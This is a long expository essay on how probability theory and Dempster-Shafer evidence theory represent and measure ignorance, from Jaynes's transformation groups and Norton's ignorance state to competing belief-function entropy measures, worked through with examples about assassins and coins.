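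Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, pointed out that nobody had derived this integral. He started from the discrete formula instead. Place N points along the scale, and let m(x) describe how densely they lie near x. A point near x then has probability of about p(x) / (N m(x)), and Shannon's formula gives

log N − ∫ p log(p/m).

The first term grows without limit as we add points, whatever p is, so Jaynes dropped it and kept the second. The result no longer depends on the scale, because p and m change together when we change units. It is the negative of the relative entropy of p with respect to m.

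We still have to choose m, the base measure. If we know only the range of x, the entropy is highest when p is proportional to m, so m itself serves as the distribution for complete ignorance. The familiar results for continuous quantities also depend on m. For example, maximizing entropy for a positive quantity with a known mean gives the exponential distribution only if m is constant.

Jaynes saw this as the method's remaining defect. He thought that dismissing complete ignorance on the grounds that it never occurs was as absurd as rejecting Euclidean geometry because physical points don't exist.

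### Transformation groups

Jaynes's solution was to look for changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one. Two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities, and this requirement can sometimes determine the distribution.

Suppose two observers count random events, such as clicks of a Geiger counter, to estimate their rate. Their watches run at different speeds, so a rate of λ on one watch is qλ on the other. The observers describe the same events, so their probability densities for the rate, f and g, must satisfy f(λ) = q g(qλ). Jaynes argues that if both are completely ignorant of the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge, and f and g are the same function. Then f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q, so f(λ) must be a constant divided by λ. A rate between 1 and 10 is then as probable as one between 10 and 100.

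This is the Jeffreys prior, named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys. Its integral over all positive rates is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. Jaynes replies that in practice we always know something about the scale, and that the formula holds over the range where we are ignorant. He uses the prior as the base measure m, and maximum entropy then adds any further information.

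For an unknown chance of success θ, Jaynes's method gives a density proportional to 1 / (θ(1 − θ)), which is highest near 0 and 1. He defends it with the example of a chemist testing whether an unlabelled compound dissolves in water. After one small sample dissolves, the chemist concludes that the compound is soluble, but a uniform prior gives only a 2/3 probability that the next sample will dissolve. With Jaynes's prior, nearly all the weight moves to θ = 1. Updating his prior on one success and one failure gives a uniform distribution, so for Jaynes, a uniform distribution over θ describes someone who has already seen one of each.

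Norton disputes the step that makes f and g the same function. Someone who measures a time in seconds gets a number 60 times as large as someone who measures it in minutes, and both can know this. Swapping their units therefore changes the problem, unlike swapping wine and water. He grants that the asymmetry may be too slight to matter, but then the result rests on a judgement of plausibility.

A prior of this kind can also support strong predictions. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin 2014) discusses a version of the Doomsday argument, which estimates how many humans will ever be born. This version uses the Jeffreys prior for the total and treats each person's birth rank as equally likely to be any number up to that total. The probability that the total exceeds k times the births so far is then 1/k. If 100 billion people have been born so far, we can be 95 per cent sure that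 the final total will be below 2 trillion, without considering war, disease or asteroids. This prediction depends largely on the assumption about birth ranks. But Benétreau-Dupin objects that any single prior for the total yields some such prediction, which someone ignorant of the future shouldn't be able to make.

Extreme ignorance also produces too many symmetries. Norton considers a quantity x known only to lie between 0 and 1. The quantity 1 − x also lies between 0 and 1, and applying the same operation to it returns x. The same is true of 1 − √(2x − x²). If redescription does not affect ignorance, x and both transformed quantities must have the same distribution.

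- From 1 − x, the probability that x is below 0.5 equals the probability that it is above 0.5.
- From 1 − √(2x − x²), the probability that x is below 0.5 equals the probability that it is above 0.134.

Together these leave no probability between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument with other starting values rules out the whole range from 0 to 1.

Jaynes knew of the difficulty. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he wrote of the wine and water problem that "the invariance group is too large, and no solution can conform to it", a passage Norton quotes. Norton complains that Jaynes's 2003 book drops this admission and dismisses complete ignorance as too vague to analyse. Jaynes had already made nearly the same remark about vagueness in his 1968 paper, so Norton's account of the history is a little unfair. His criticism is still fair, because Jaynes excludes the cases in which people know least.

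Bertrand's paradox concerns the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether we pick the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint at random. Jaynes's solution was supposed to be his main success. He noted that the problem doesn't specify the circle's position, so a small shift of the circle shouldn't affect the answer, and this selects 1/2. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* argues that his method can produce each of the rival answers, because the mathematical form of a symmetry depends on how we pick the chord.

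### Norton's ignorance state

Norton thinks that the paradoxes have led people to blame the wrong assumption. His argument goes as follows.

1. Beliefs need reasons. If no reason distinguishes several outcomes, we should believe them equally, and if two descriptions differ only in their labels, we should hold the same beliefs under both.
2. Someone completely ignorant of the man's country has the same degree of belief in France, Ireland and Great Britain. Call it I. It lies somewhere between certainty and complete disbelief, and it need not be a number.
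3. The same person is equally ignorant about France and the British Isles. France still has degree I, so the British Isles must have it too. Repeating this for other mergers gives I to every contingent proposition, meaning every statement that logic alone doesn't settle.
4. If I were a probability, Ireland and Great Britain would each have I, and the British Isles would have 2I. So I would equal 2I and be zero, but the three countries' probabilities must add up to 1.

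So no probability distribution represents complete ignorance. Philosophers usually respond by rejecting the principle of indifference, but Norton keeps it and gives up the assumption that degrees of belief are probabilities.

One objection to the third step is that a list of two countries and a list of three are different kinds of list. Norton accepts that this weakens the step, but reaches the same conclusion with another argument. Suppose we decode a message and then discover that we used the wrong code book, which replaced every statement with its negation. If we had no idea whether a statement was true, this discovery would not change our degree of belief in it, so every contingent statement must have the same degree of belief as its negation.

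Norton adds only that a statement has at least as much support as any statement that implies it. "France" implies "France or Ireland", so "France or Ireland" has at least as much support as "France". "France or Ireland" also has the same support as its negation, "Great Britain". "Great Britain" implies "not France", which has the same support as "France". So "France or Ireland" has at most as much support as "France", and the two are equal.

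Whether this works depends on what counts as a mere change of labels. Paris requires a symmetry to preserve the logical structure of statements, so that "A or B" becomes "the new A or the new B". Negation fails this test, because the negation of "France or Ireland" is "neither France nor Ireland", not "not France or not Ireland". By Paris's standard, someone who knows that exactly one of three countries is correct has a reason to treat "France" and "not France" differently, since one country makes "France" true and two make "not France" true. Norton could answer that counting countries takes for granted the list that is in dispute. The disagreement seems to be about whether having the list counts as knowledge. I think it does when we know that one of three assassins did it, but it's much harder to see what the list tells us when it is an arbitrary division of a continuous range.

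Norton's state is appealing because it separates having no idea whether a claim is true from thinking it improbable. Benétreau-Dupin gives the example of the claim that Shakespeare's play *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. If 20,000 lengths are equally likely, this claim has a probability of 1/20,000. He would also give a very low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. Of the two, only the claim about the film would surprise him if it were true, but a single distribution can give both the same probability.

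Entropy offers a partial defence of the single distribution. Someone with a uniform distribution over 20,000 possible lengths for the play expects 14.3 bits of surprise on learning the length, and gets exactly that. For a yes-or-no question in which "yes" has probability 1/20,000, the expected surprise is only 0.0008 bits, so a "yes", at 14.3 bits, is far more surprising than expected. But the defence depends on how we frame the question, because this difference disappears if we ask only whether the play is 16,633 words long.

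### What the ignorance state gives up

Norton's state is not additive. If there are a million possible outcomes, the statement that the true one is among the first 999,999 has the same degree I as the statement that it is the last one.

Representing ignorance by a single degree of belief, I, also rules out conditioning. For probabilities, if A implies B, then P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B). Norton (2006), in a longer draft of *Ignorance and Indifference*, asks whether degrees of belief could follow a similar rule with another operation in place of multiplication. A and B both have degree I, so combining "A given B" with I must give I. Combining certainty with I also gives I, as it must when A and B are the same statement. If different inputs always give different results, then "A given B" must be certain. Someone ignorant about 1,000 exclusive outcomes who learned that the true one was among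 the first 999 would therefore become certain of the first and, by the same reasoning, of the second. Norton sensibly gives up the rule.

He accepts that the state is "resistant to both addition and Bayesian updating", and says it already has a use in reasoning about indeterministic physical systems. Benétreau-Dupin objects that it is unclear how such a state could change, and prefers sets of distributions, whose members we can update one by one.

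I think assigning degree I to every statement gives up too much to work as a method of reasoning. A detective who starts this way has no rule for what to believe about the murder after finding the first fingerprint. The argument is more useful for showing that no single probability distribution, uniform or otherwise, can represent complete ignorance if that ignorance must stay the same however we divide the outcomes.

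### The penny and life on Mars

Keynes proposed a less drastic change. He kept the probability and added a second quantity, the weight of an argument, meaning roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind it. In one of his examples, an urn contains black and white balls in equal numbers, and another contains them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but the argument has more weight for the urn whose proportions we know. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but in Keynes's account it always adds weight.

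Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003) uses a similar contrast. Someone who has examined a penny carefully and found it fair gives heads a probability of 1/2. The same person might also give 1/2 to the claim that there was once life on Mars. Five tails in a row would hardly change their belief about the penny, but one new fact about Mars could completely change their belief about life there.

To represent the difference, Jaynes introduced the statement A_p, defined as "the probability of A is p, whatever else you have been told." A person's beliefs about the penny are a distribution over p concentrated near 1/2, and their beliefs about Mars are a much wider distribution. Both distributions average to 1/2, the ordinary probability. To most statisticians, this looks like a second-order distribution under another name.

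For repeated trials, the spread of the distribution over p determines how far one result moves the probability. If the distribution has mean M and variance V (the average squared distance from the mean), one success raises the probability of another from M to M + V/M. For a coin known to be fair, V is 0 and one head changes nothing. For the untested coin, with belief spread evenly over p, V is 1/12, so one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3.

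Mars is harder because there is no series of trials. Updating the distribution over p after finding, say, a suspicious mineral requires judging how likely the mineral would be if "the probability of life is 0.3" were true. It's not clear what that statement means for something that either happened or didn't. The A_p distribution describes how unstable the belief is, but not how to revise it.

### One bit from two coins

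The next toss of a coin known to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit. So does the next toss of a coin that has either two heads or two tails, if each possibility gets a probability of 1/2.

We can split that bit into expected entropy and mutual information. The expected entropy is the entropy the toss would still have, on average, if we knew which kind of coin we held, and the mutual information is the rest.

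- For the fair coin, there is only one kind, and its toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The split is 1 + 0.
- For the double-sided coin, the toss has no entropy once we know the kind. The split is 0 + 1.

A coin that could have any bias, with belief spread evenly, falls between them.

| Coin | Entropy of next toss | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Probability of heads after one head | Entropy of ten tosses |
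|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any bias, evenly spread | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.667 | 8.45 |

The last column gives defenders of ordinary probability a good argument. The three coins look the same only over a single toss. Ten tosses of the fair coin have an entropy of 10 bits, but ten tosses of the double-sided coin have only 1 bit, because the first toss determines the rest. Shannon entropy distinguishes these states when the frame includes enough future tosses, so we may not need a separate measure of ignorance.

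Mutual information can rise as evidence accumulates, so it doesn't measure a lack of evidence. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that a coin is fair and gives 1 per cent to its having two heads. The mutual information between the next toss and the kind of coin is 0.01 bits. If the coin then lands heads seven times in a row, the probability that it has two heads rises to 0.56 and the mutual information to 0.32 bits. The person now has more evidence, and more weight in Keynes's sense, but the mutual information is about 30 times higher. It measures how much they could still learn about the next toss from finding out the kind of coin.

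### A prior for the prior

The split also depends on probabilities that the evidence may not supply. The double-sided coin gets 0 + 1 because we gave each kind a probability of 1/2. If we had given the two-headed kind 0.9, the split would have been 0 + 0.47. If a shopkeeper had tossed a fair coin to decide which kind to hand over, 1/2 would be well founded, but the split would be the same for someone who chose 1/2 knowing nothing about the shopkeeper. The Peter and Paul example has the same problem, with assassins instead of kinds of coin.

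A defender can respond by adding the shopkeeper to the model, with a distribution over how they choose. This separates the two cases, since the shopkeeper's past choices would now be informative in only one of them. But the new distribution needs a justification too. Adding levels without adding new kinds of evidence doesn't help, because a distribution over second-order distributions averages to a single second-order distribution with the same predictions.

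Keynes's paradox also arises when we assign a uniform distribution over probability distributions. If we treat all distributions over France, Ireland and Great Britain as equally likely, the average probability of France is 1/3, but if we treat all distributions over France and the British Isles as equally likely, it is 1/2.

Another problem is that maximum entropy can give a different answer when it is used to choose the second-order distribution than when it is applied to the outcomes directly. *Invariant Equivocation* develops a proposal by Masterton to take the highest-entropy density over the candidate probability functions and then average the functions, weighted by that density. If we know only that a coin is at least as likely to land heads as tails, maximum entropy applied to the toss gives heads a probability of 1/2. Masterton's method spreads belief evenly over the probabilities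 from 1/2 to 1, which gives heads an average probability of 3/4.

Paris defends 1/2 with a race between two horses he knows nothing about. He already believes that each is at least as likely to win as the other, so writing down as knowledge that the first is at least as likely to win as the second shouldn't change his odds. His point holds if the statement is only his own opinion. If it is information about the coin, 3/4 looks more sensible to me. The same rule gives either answer, depending on whether we apply it to the toss or to the probability of heads.

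With enough data, the choice of prior often stops mattering. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads, θ, gives 0.667 for the next toss, and Jaynes's prior, 1 / (θ(1 − θ)), gives 0.7. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two predictions differ by less than 0.001. A person who can keep tossing the coin has little reason to worry about where the second-order distribution came from. But Mr. Jones was murdered only once, so there are no repeated trials to correct a bad choice of prior over the suspects.

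## How can probability be left uncommitted, and how is the amount measured?

The statistician Arthur Dempster outlined Dempster-Shafer theory in 1967, and Glenn Shafer reworked it in 1976. The theory can leave belief in a group of outcomes undivided, as with the 0.5 for "Peter or Paul", so it doesn't need a prior over probabilities. Measuring how much belief someone has left undivided is harder. Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas, which give different results even for the three assassins.

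### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m gives each set of outcomes a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for the empty set and a total of 1. The mass on a set is the belief that the truth lies somewhere in that set, without evidence to narrow it further. The mass on "Peter or Paul" is therefore not the sum of the masses on Peter and on Paul, which are both zero.

Every event A then has two numbers:

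Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over the sets B that lie wholly inside A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over the sets B that share at least one outcome with A.

The belief in A is the mass that guarantees A. The plausibility of A is the mass that doesn't rule A out, which equals 1 minus the belief that A is false. Peter has belief 0 and plausibility 0.5. "Peter or Mary" has belief 0.5 and plausibility 1. For Mary, both numbers are 0.5, because the coin toss fixes her probability.

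If all the mass is on single outcomes, belief and plausibility are equal for every event, and the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution. At the other extreme, the vacuous mass function puts all its mass on the whole frame, so every event except the whole frame has belief 0 and every event except the empty one has plausibility 1.

The vacuous mass function has many of the properties Norton wanted in a state of complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about where a man comes from gives France belief 0 and plausibility 1, whether the alternatives are Ireland and Great Britain or just the British Isles. "Not France" gets the same two values. Unlike Norton's state, a mass function can also represent partial evidence, such as a coin toss that determines only Mary's share of the probability.

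A mass function also implies a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that keeps each event between its belief and its plausibility. The set consists of the distributions obtained by dividing each group's mass among its members in any proportions. For the assassins, it contains every possible split between Peter and Paul.

Some credal sets, however, come from no mass function. Suppose the police know only that none of the three suspects has a probability above 0.5. Any two suspects together then have a probability of at least 0.5, although each one alone may have zero. To match these bounds, a mass function would need to put 0.5 on each of the three pairs. Those masses add up to 1.5, so the set of all three would need a mass of −0.5 to bring the total to 1, and masses cannot be negative.

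### The size of the undivided sets

In 1985 Dubois and Prade proposed a measure of uncommitted mass that most later work has kept. It is called nonspecificity:

N(m) = sum over sets A of m(A) × log2 |A|,

where |A| is the number of outcomes in A. This is Hartley's measure for each set, averaged with the masses as weights. For the assassins it is 0.5 × log2(2) + 0.5 × log2(1) = 0.5 bits. For the even split (0.25, 0.25 and 0.5) it is zero, because every set has one member. The half bit is the same one that the grouping property assigned to the choice between Peter and Paul. In Shannon entropy it was mixed in with the bit from the coin toss, and here it stands alone.

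Nonspecificity depends on the frame. Complete ignorance about three countries, France, Ireland and Great Britain, has a nonspecificity of log2(3) = 1.585 bits. Merging Ireland and Great Britain reduces this to 1 bit. The vacuous mass function still gives France belief 0 and plausibility 1 after the merger, whereas the uniform distribution changes France's probability.

Dezert and Tchamova (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Measures of Uncertainty of Basic Belief Assignments*, regard this growth as essential. They consider a source that knows nothing about a longer list of possibilities more ignorant than one that knows nothing about a shorter list. This is convincing for a list of suspects, where each extra name is another person to investigate, but less so when the longer list only divides the same map into more regions.

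### Conflict between the sets

Nonspecificity is zero for every ordinary probability distribution, so a fair coin and a certainty get the same score. To cover the rest of the uncertainty, researchers added a second component, conflict. Harmanec (1999), in *Measures of Uncertainty and Information*, describes conflict as disagreement within the evidence, which grows with the number of disagreeing pieces and with how evenly matched they are. (The name fits some cases badly. A known fair coin has one bit of conflict, but no two pieces of evidence about it disagree.)

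Most of the formulas for conflict have the form

C(m) = sum over sets A of m(A) × log2(1 / f(A)),

where f(A) is a score for how well the rest of the evidence agrees with A. Ulrich Höhle used the belief in A, Ronald Yager its plausibility, and Hung Nguyen simply the mass m(A). George Klir, who spent decades on these questions, and Arthur Ramer took each set B, found the fraction of its members that also belong to A, and averaged these fractions using the masses. If every set has a single member, each version reduces to Shannon entropy.

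In the assassins story, the sets {Peter, Paul} and {Mary} don't overlap, so f is 0.5 for both under all four definitions. Conflict is 1 bit, the entropy of the man-or-woman toss. Adding the nonspecificity gives 1.5 bits, which is also the entropy of the even split. By the grouping property, conflict plus nonspecificity equals the Shannon entropy of the distribution that splits each mass evenly whenever the sets don't overlap. Several totals of this kind appeared between 1988 and 1993, and all of them give the same value whether the detective leaves the men's 0.5 undivided or splits it evenly.

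When the sets overlap, the formulas give different results. Suppose the police receive two equally credible tips, one that the killer is Peter or Paul and the other that it is Paul or Mary, so each pair gets a mass of 0.5. Both tips would be true if Paul did it. Yager's measure gives a conflict of zero, because each pair has plausibility 1. Höhle's and Nguyen's measures each give 1 bit, and Klir and Ramer's gives 0.415. Adding the nonspecificity of 1 bit brings the totals to 1, 2 and 1.415 bits.

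### The highest entropy in the set

Another measure, upper entropy, has no separate components. It is the highest Shannon entropy of any distribution in the credal set, and several groups arrived at it independently in the early 1990s. For the assassins, it is 1.5 bits, the entropy of the even split. It is also 1.5 bits for a detective who believes in the even split, whose credal set contains only that distribution.

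Harmanec defends upper entropy as the measure of total uncertainty. He thinks nonspecificity and conflict describe the quality of the evidence rather than uncertainty about the thing itself. Someone designing a code for messages needs to know how many bits to allow, and it doesn't matter whether the uncertainty comes from vague or conflicting evidence.

To illustrate his point with the assassins, suppose someone who knows who the killer is will answer yes-or-no questions. The detective first asks whether it was Mary and, if not, whether it was Peter. Half the time one question is enough and half the time it takes two, so the average is 1.5 questions, however Big Boss divided the men's share. The average is therefore the same whether the detective leaves the men's mass undivided or splits it evenly. A detective who learned the true division might need fewer questions. For example, one would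 be enough if the detective knew that Big Boss always sends Peter when the coin lands heads.

The lower entropy, which is the smallest Shannon entropy in the credal set, reflects that possibility. It is 1 bit when the men's mass is undivided and 1.5 bits when it is split evenly. Lower entropy therefore distinguishes the two detectives, but it gives the lower number to the one who knows less, which is odd for a measure of total uncertainty.

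### Total ignorance against a fair draw

Some researchers think the main fault of upper entropy is that it gives complete ignorance about three suspects the same 1.585 bits as a fair three-way draw. Jiroušek and Shenoy (2016), in *Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argue that the vacuous mass function, which represents complete ignorance, should score higher than the fair draw. Their working paper, *A New Definition of Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, supports this by contrasting an urn with known proportions and one with unknown proportions, much as Keynes did.

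Their measure adds nonspecificity to the Shannon entropy of a single distribution that stands in for the mass function. There are two main candidate rules for finding this distribution.

The pignistic transform divides each mass evenly among the members of its set. The name comes from the Latin word for a wager, because Smets proposed the transform for turning beliefs into betting odds. For the assassins, it again gives the even split.

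The plausibility transform takes the plausibility of each single outcome and rescales them to add up to 1. Each assassin has a plausibility of 0.5, so each gets 1/3. The entropy of this distribution is 1.585 bits, and adding the nonspecificity gives a total of 2.085 bits. The transform leaves the even split unchanged, with a total of 1.5 bits.

The two transforms can rank outcomes in opposite orders. In an example from Jiroušek and Shenoy, retold here with suspects, the evidence puts a mass of 0.30 on suspect 1, 0.01 on suspect 2, and 0.69 on the whole group from suspect 2 to suspect 70. The pignistic transform gives suspect 1 a probability of 0.30 and suspect 2 a probability of 0.02, so suspect 1 is fifteen times as likely. But their plausibilities are 0.30 and 0.70, so under the plausibility transform suspect 2 is 2.33 times as likely as suspect 1.

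Jiroušek and Shenoy choose the plausibility transform because it fits Dempster's rule, the theory's method for combining independent pieces of evidence. If one piece of evidence makes suspect 1 fifteen times as likely as suspect 2, a second piece that is identical but independent should raise the ratio to 225. Combining the two pieces by Dempster's rule and then applying the pignistic transform gives a ratio of only 4.33. With the plausibility transform, the ratios multiply as they should.

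The plausibility transform achieves this consistency, but it can give a probability outside the range between belief and plausibility, which Dezert and Tchamova find unacceptable. In their example, one outcome has a mass of 0.2 and the other two share 0.8. The first outcome has belief and plausibility of exactly 0.2, but the transform gives it 0.11. Similarly, Mary's probability is 0.5 because of an actual coin toss, and the transform lowers it to 1/3. In the example with 70 suspects, the evidence fixes suspect 1 at 0.30, and the transform gives less than 0.01. The objection seems decisive if the mass function describes bounds on a real chance. Jiroušek and Shenoy deny that it does, and they reject the credal set as a reading of Dempster-Shafer theory because it doesn't fit Dempster's rule either.

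The most popular formula of all is Deng entropy, which the Chinese researcher Yong Deng proposed in 2016:

D(m) = sum over sets A of m(A) × log2((2^|A| − 1) / m(A)).

Deng entropy is Nguyen's conflict measure plus a term like nonspecificity that counts the non-empty subsets of A instead of its members. A pair has three non-empty subsets, so the assassin example has 0.5 × log2(6) + 0.5 × log2(2) = 1.79 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the even split.

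The table compares these measures in bits. Its last two columns are for a detective who knows only the three names and one who knows that Big Boss drew lots.

| Measure | 0.5 on the pair, 0.5 on Mary | Even split | Vacuous | 1/3 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonspecificity | 0.5 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |
| Nonspecificity plus Nguyen's conflict | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Upper entropy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
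| Lower entropy | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Deng entropy | 1.79 | 1.5 | 2.81 | 1.585 |
| Jiroušek and Shenoy | 2.085 | 1.5 | 3.17 | 1.585 |
| Upper entropy plus nonspecificity | 2 | 1.5 | 3.17 | 1.585 |

The values above 1.585 can't be amounts of missing information in Hartley's sense. Two yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify one of three suspects, so nobody can be missing 3.17 bits about the killer. The excess must measure something else, presumably uncertainty about the probabilities, and nothing in the formulas justifies counting a bit of that the same as a bit of missing information about the killer.

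### Requirements for a total

Shannon could derive his formula from a few requirements. Researchers have tried to do the same for mass functions, and most of their lists include some of the following:

- Probability consistency: for an ordinary distribution, the measure equals Shannon entropy.
- Set consistency: if all the mass is on one set, the measure equals Hartley's log2 of its size.
- Monotonicity: the measure falls when mass moves from a set to a smaller set inside it, since the evidence has become more specific.
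- Additivity: for two unrelated questions, the total is the sum of the separate totals.
- Subadditivity: for any two questions, the joint total is at most the sum of the separate ones, because treating them separately can only lose information about how they are linked.

These requirements can't all hold. The first makes a uniform distribution over n outcomes score log2(n), and the second gives the vacuous mass function the same score. Dividing the vacuous mass function's mass equally among single outcomes produces the uniform distribution, and strict monotonicity requires this change to lower the score. Upper entropy meets the first two requirements but not strict monotonicity. Jiroušek and Shenoy drop the second requirement, set consistency, and require that the vacuous mass function alone has the highest score.

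Deng entropy fails most of the requirements on the list. On a frame of two outcomes, the vacuous mass function has a Deng entropy of log2(3) = 1.585 bits. If evidence then commits 0.2 to each outcome and leaves 0.6 undivided, Deng entropy rises to log2(5) = 2.32 bits, so a person who has learned something gets a higher score than one who knows nothing. Deng entropy is also not additive. Complete ignorance about whether it will rain scores 1.585 bits, and so does complete ignorance about whether it will be windy. Together they should score 3.17 bits, but the joint frame has four outcomes and fifteen non-empty subsets, so its Deng entropy is log2(15) = 3.91 bits.

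Dezert and Tchamova tested 45 measures against four requirements. A measure must be zero for certainty, increase with the size of the frame under total ignorance, agree with Shannon entropy, and reach its maximum only for the vacuous mass function. Only five measures passed, including Jiroušek and Shenoy's. Dezert and Tchamova argue that even these five lack a proper justification, because each depends on an arbitrary choice of a distribution to represent the mass function.

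A measure can be subadditive and still give the vacuous mass function the highest score. One example is the sum of nonspecificity and upper entropy (the last row of the table above), which Yutaka Maeda and Hidetomo Ichihashi proposed in 1993. Both terms are subadditive, so their sum is too, and only the vacuous mass function maximizes it. Dezert and Tchamova also reject subadditivity, which they think is generally incompatible with giving the vacuous mass function the highest score, but this sum is one of the five measures they did not rule out.

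Subadditivity may still be the wrong requirement. Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026), in *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory*, point out that a belief can mean a lower bound on a probability or a summary of evidence, and that the two readings may call for different requirements. Researchers have questioned monotonicity, for instance, because it fits badly with Dempster's rule. But authors who propose a measure rarely state which reading they mean.

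### The search for a subadditive measure

Subadditivity matters most to people who want an equivalent of mutual information for belief functions. The mutual information of two variables is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero only when the variables are independent, so learning algorithms use it to decide which variables in a model to connect. An entropy for mass functions would support the same method if it were strictly subadditive, meaning that the joint entropy equals the sum of the separate entropies only when the variables are independent.

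In *About Twenty-Five Naughty Entropies in Belief Function Theory*, Jiroušek and Kratochvíl (2025) checked 25 measures and found none that is strictly subadditive. They tested 22 of them by generating thousands of random mass functions and looking for violations. They took results for the other three from the literature because computing those measures requires solving an optimization problem.

The monotonicity test used 2,000 pairs of mass functions, with the second in each pair made by moving some mass in the first to a smaller set. Nonspecificity fell every time, as theory requires, and so did Jiroušek and Shenoy's measure. But a counterexample built by hand later showed that their measure is not monotonic. On a frame of five outcomes, moving a mass of 0.02 to a smaller set raised the measure's total from 2.181 to 2.184 bits. The move lowered the plausibility of the leading outcome, which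 made the transformed distribution more even, and this outweighed the fall in nonspecificity.

Of the 22 measures, only nonspecificity satisfied subadditivity in all 2,000 random trials. Jiroušek and Shenoy had already published a counterexample to their own measure. It assigns masses of 0.1 each to "rain and wind" and "rain, no wind", 0.3 each to "dry and windy" and "dry, no wind", and the remaining 0.2 to all four together. Their measure gives a joint total of 2.35 bits, but 1.12 for rain alone and 1.20 for wind alone, which add up to only 2.32. It failed in fewer than 2 per cent of the random trials, and the version with the pignistic transform failed in 0.15 per cent.

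| Measure | Equals Shannon entropy for distributions | Monotonic | Additive | Subadditive | Highest only for the vacuous case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonspecificity | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nonspecificity plus Nguyen's conflict | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Upper entropy | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Deng entropy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Jiroušek and Shenoy | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
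| Upper entropy plus nonspecificity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Maeda and Ichihashi's sum has the best record. An earlier paper by Jiroušek and Kratochvíl, *A tribute to Klir's research on entropy for belief functions*, credits this to the nonspecificity term, which supplies the monotonicity that upper entropy lacks. But the sum isn't strictly subadditive. Suppose a report has a 1/4 chance of being reliable. If it is, there will be rain and wind, and if it isn't, nothing follows, so a mass of 3/4 stays on all four combinations of rain and wind. Rain alone then has 1/4 committed and 3/4 open, and so does wind. The joint total is 3.5 bits and the separate totals are 1.75 each, so the mutual information is zero, even though rain and wind are linked by the same report. Two independent, equally reliable reports, one about rain and one about wind, would put 1/16 on "rain and wind" instead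 of 1/4.

Harmanec reports that upper entropy is the smallest measure satisfying a particular set of eight requirements, and that no measure satisfying them can be strictly subadditive, because upper entropy isn't. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl suggest that an information theory of belief functions may have to abandon Shannon's approach. They add that imperfect measures are still useful for heuristics, since a high value of the resulting "mutual information" usually indicates a strong relationship.

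Researchers have not settled whether the better measures take too much computation to be practical. According to Pellegrini and Brunelli, programs can now compute upper entropy efficiently except in truly extreme cases. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl used a general optimization package, which sometimes failed to return an answer. They recommend against using Maeda and Ichihashi's measure in learning algorithms that must repeat the calculation many times.

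### Sixty-five measures and an assumption

Pellegrini and Brunelli collected 65 measures, 43 of them from the last decade, and traced how each grew out of earlier ones. Deng entropy has the most direct descendants, although critics had shown early on that it fails reasonable requirements. Many of its descendants share its faults. Most of the new measures are small variations on old ones, and their proposers demonstrate their advantage on a few numerical examples they chose themselves. For many, nobody has checked the formal properties. The choice of measure has practical effects because engineers use these measures in fault diagnosis and to decide how much weight to give each sensor when they combine readings.

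Their more interesting criticism is of the assumption, shared by nearly everyone in the field, that total uncertainty is the sum of nonspecificity and conflict. A plain sum gives the two equal weights and lets a surplus of one make up for a shortage of the other. Nobody has shown that the conditions for such a trade-off hold. The two terms also have different ranges. With three outcomes, nonspecificity is at most log2(3) ≈ 1.585 bits, but Nguyen's conflict can reach log2(7) ≈ 2.81 bits, because seven non-empty sets can carry mass.

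A coin known to be fair has 1 bit of conflict and no nonspecificity. A coin about which nothing is known, represented by the vacuous mass function, has 1 bit of nonspecificity and no conflict. The total is 1 bit in both cases, so it loses the distinction that its two parts were meant to capture. Jiroušek and Shenoy's version separates the cases by giving the unknown coin 2 bits, but only because its first term counts 1 bit of conflict even though there is no evidence to conflict.

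Shannon's sums have a better foundation in the grouping property. Jiroušek and Shenoy tried to include a counterpart for mass functions but could not find a formula that satisfied it. Without such a derivation, adding the two kinds of uncertainty is only a convention. Dezert and Tchamova also expect the two kinds to be intertwined rather than additive, and *An Effective Measure of Uncertainty of Basic Belief Assignments* proposes a single formula intended to capture the connection. Reporting a separate number for each kind avoids the problem, but some pairs of mass functions can then no longer be ranked.

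### The gap between upper and lower entropy

Credal sets raise the same questions, and in machine learning they often arise without a mass function. If several trained models each predict a distribution over the answers, the set of all mixtures of their predictions is a credal set. One popular approach takes upper entropy as the total uncertainty, lower entropy as the part due to chance, and the difference as a measure of ignorance. For the assassins, this difference is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits when the men's mass is undivided and zero when it is split evenly, and nonspecificity gives the same values.

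Nonspecificity and the width of the entropy range don't always agree. Suppose the evidence gives the main suspect a mass of 0.95 and leaves 0.05 undecided between that suspect and one other. Nonspecificity is 0.05 bits. The other suspect's probability can be anything from 0 to 0.05, so entropy ranges from 0 to 0.286 bits, a width nearly six times the nonspecificity.

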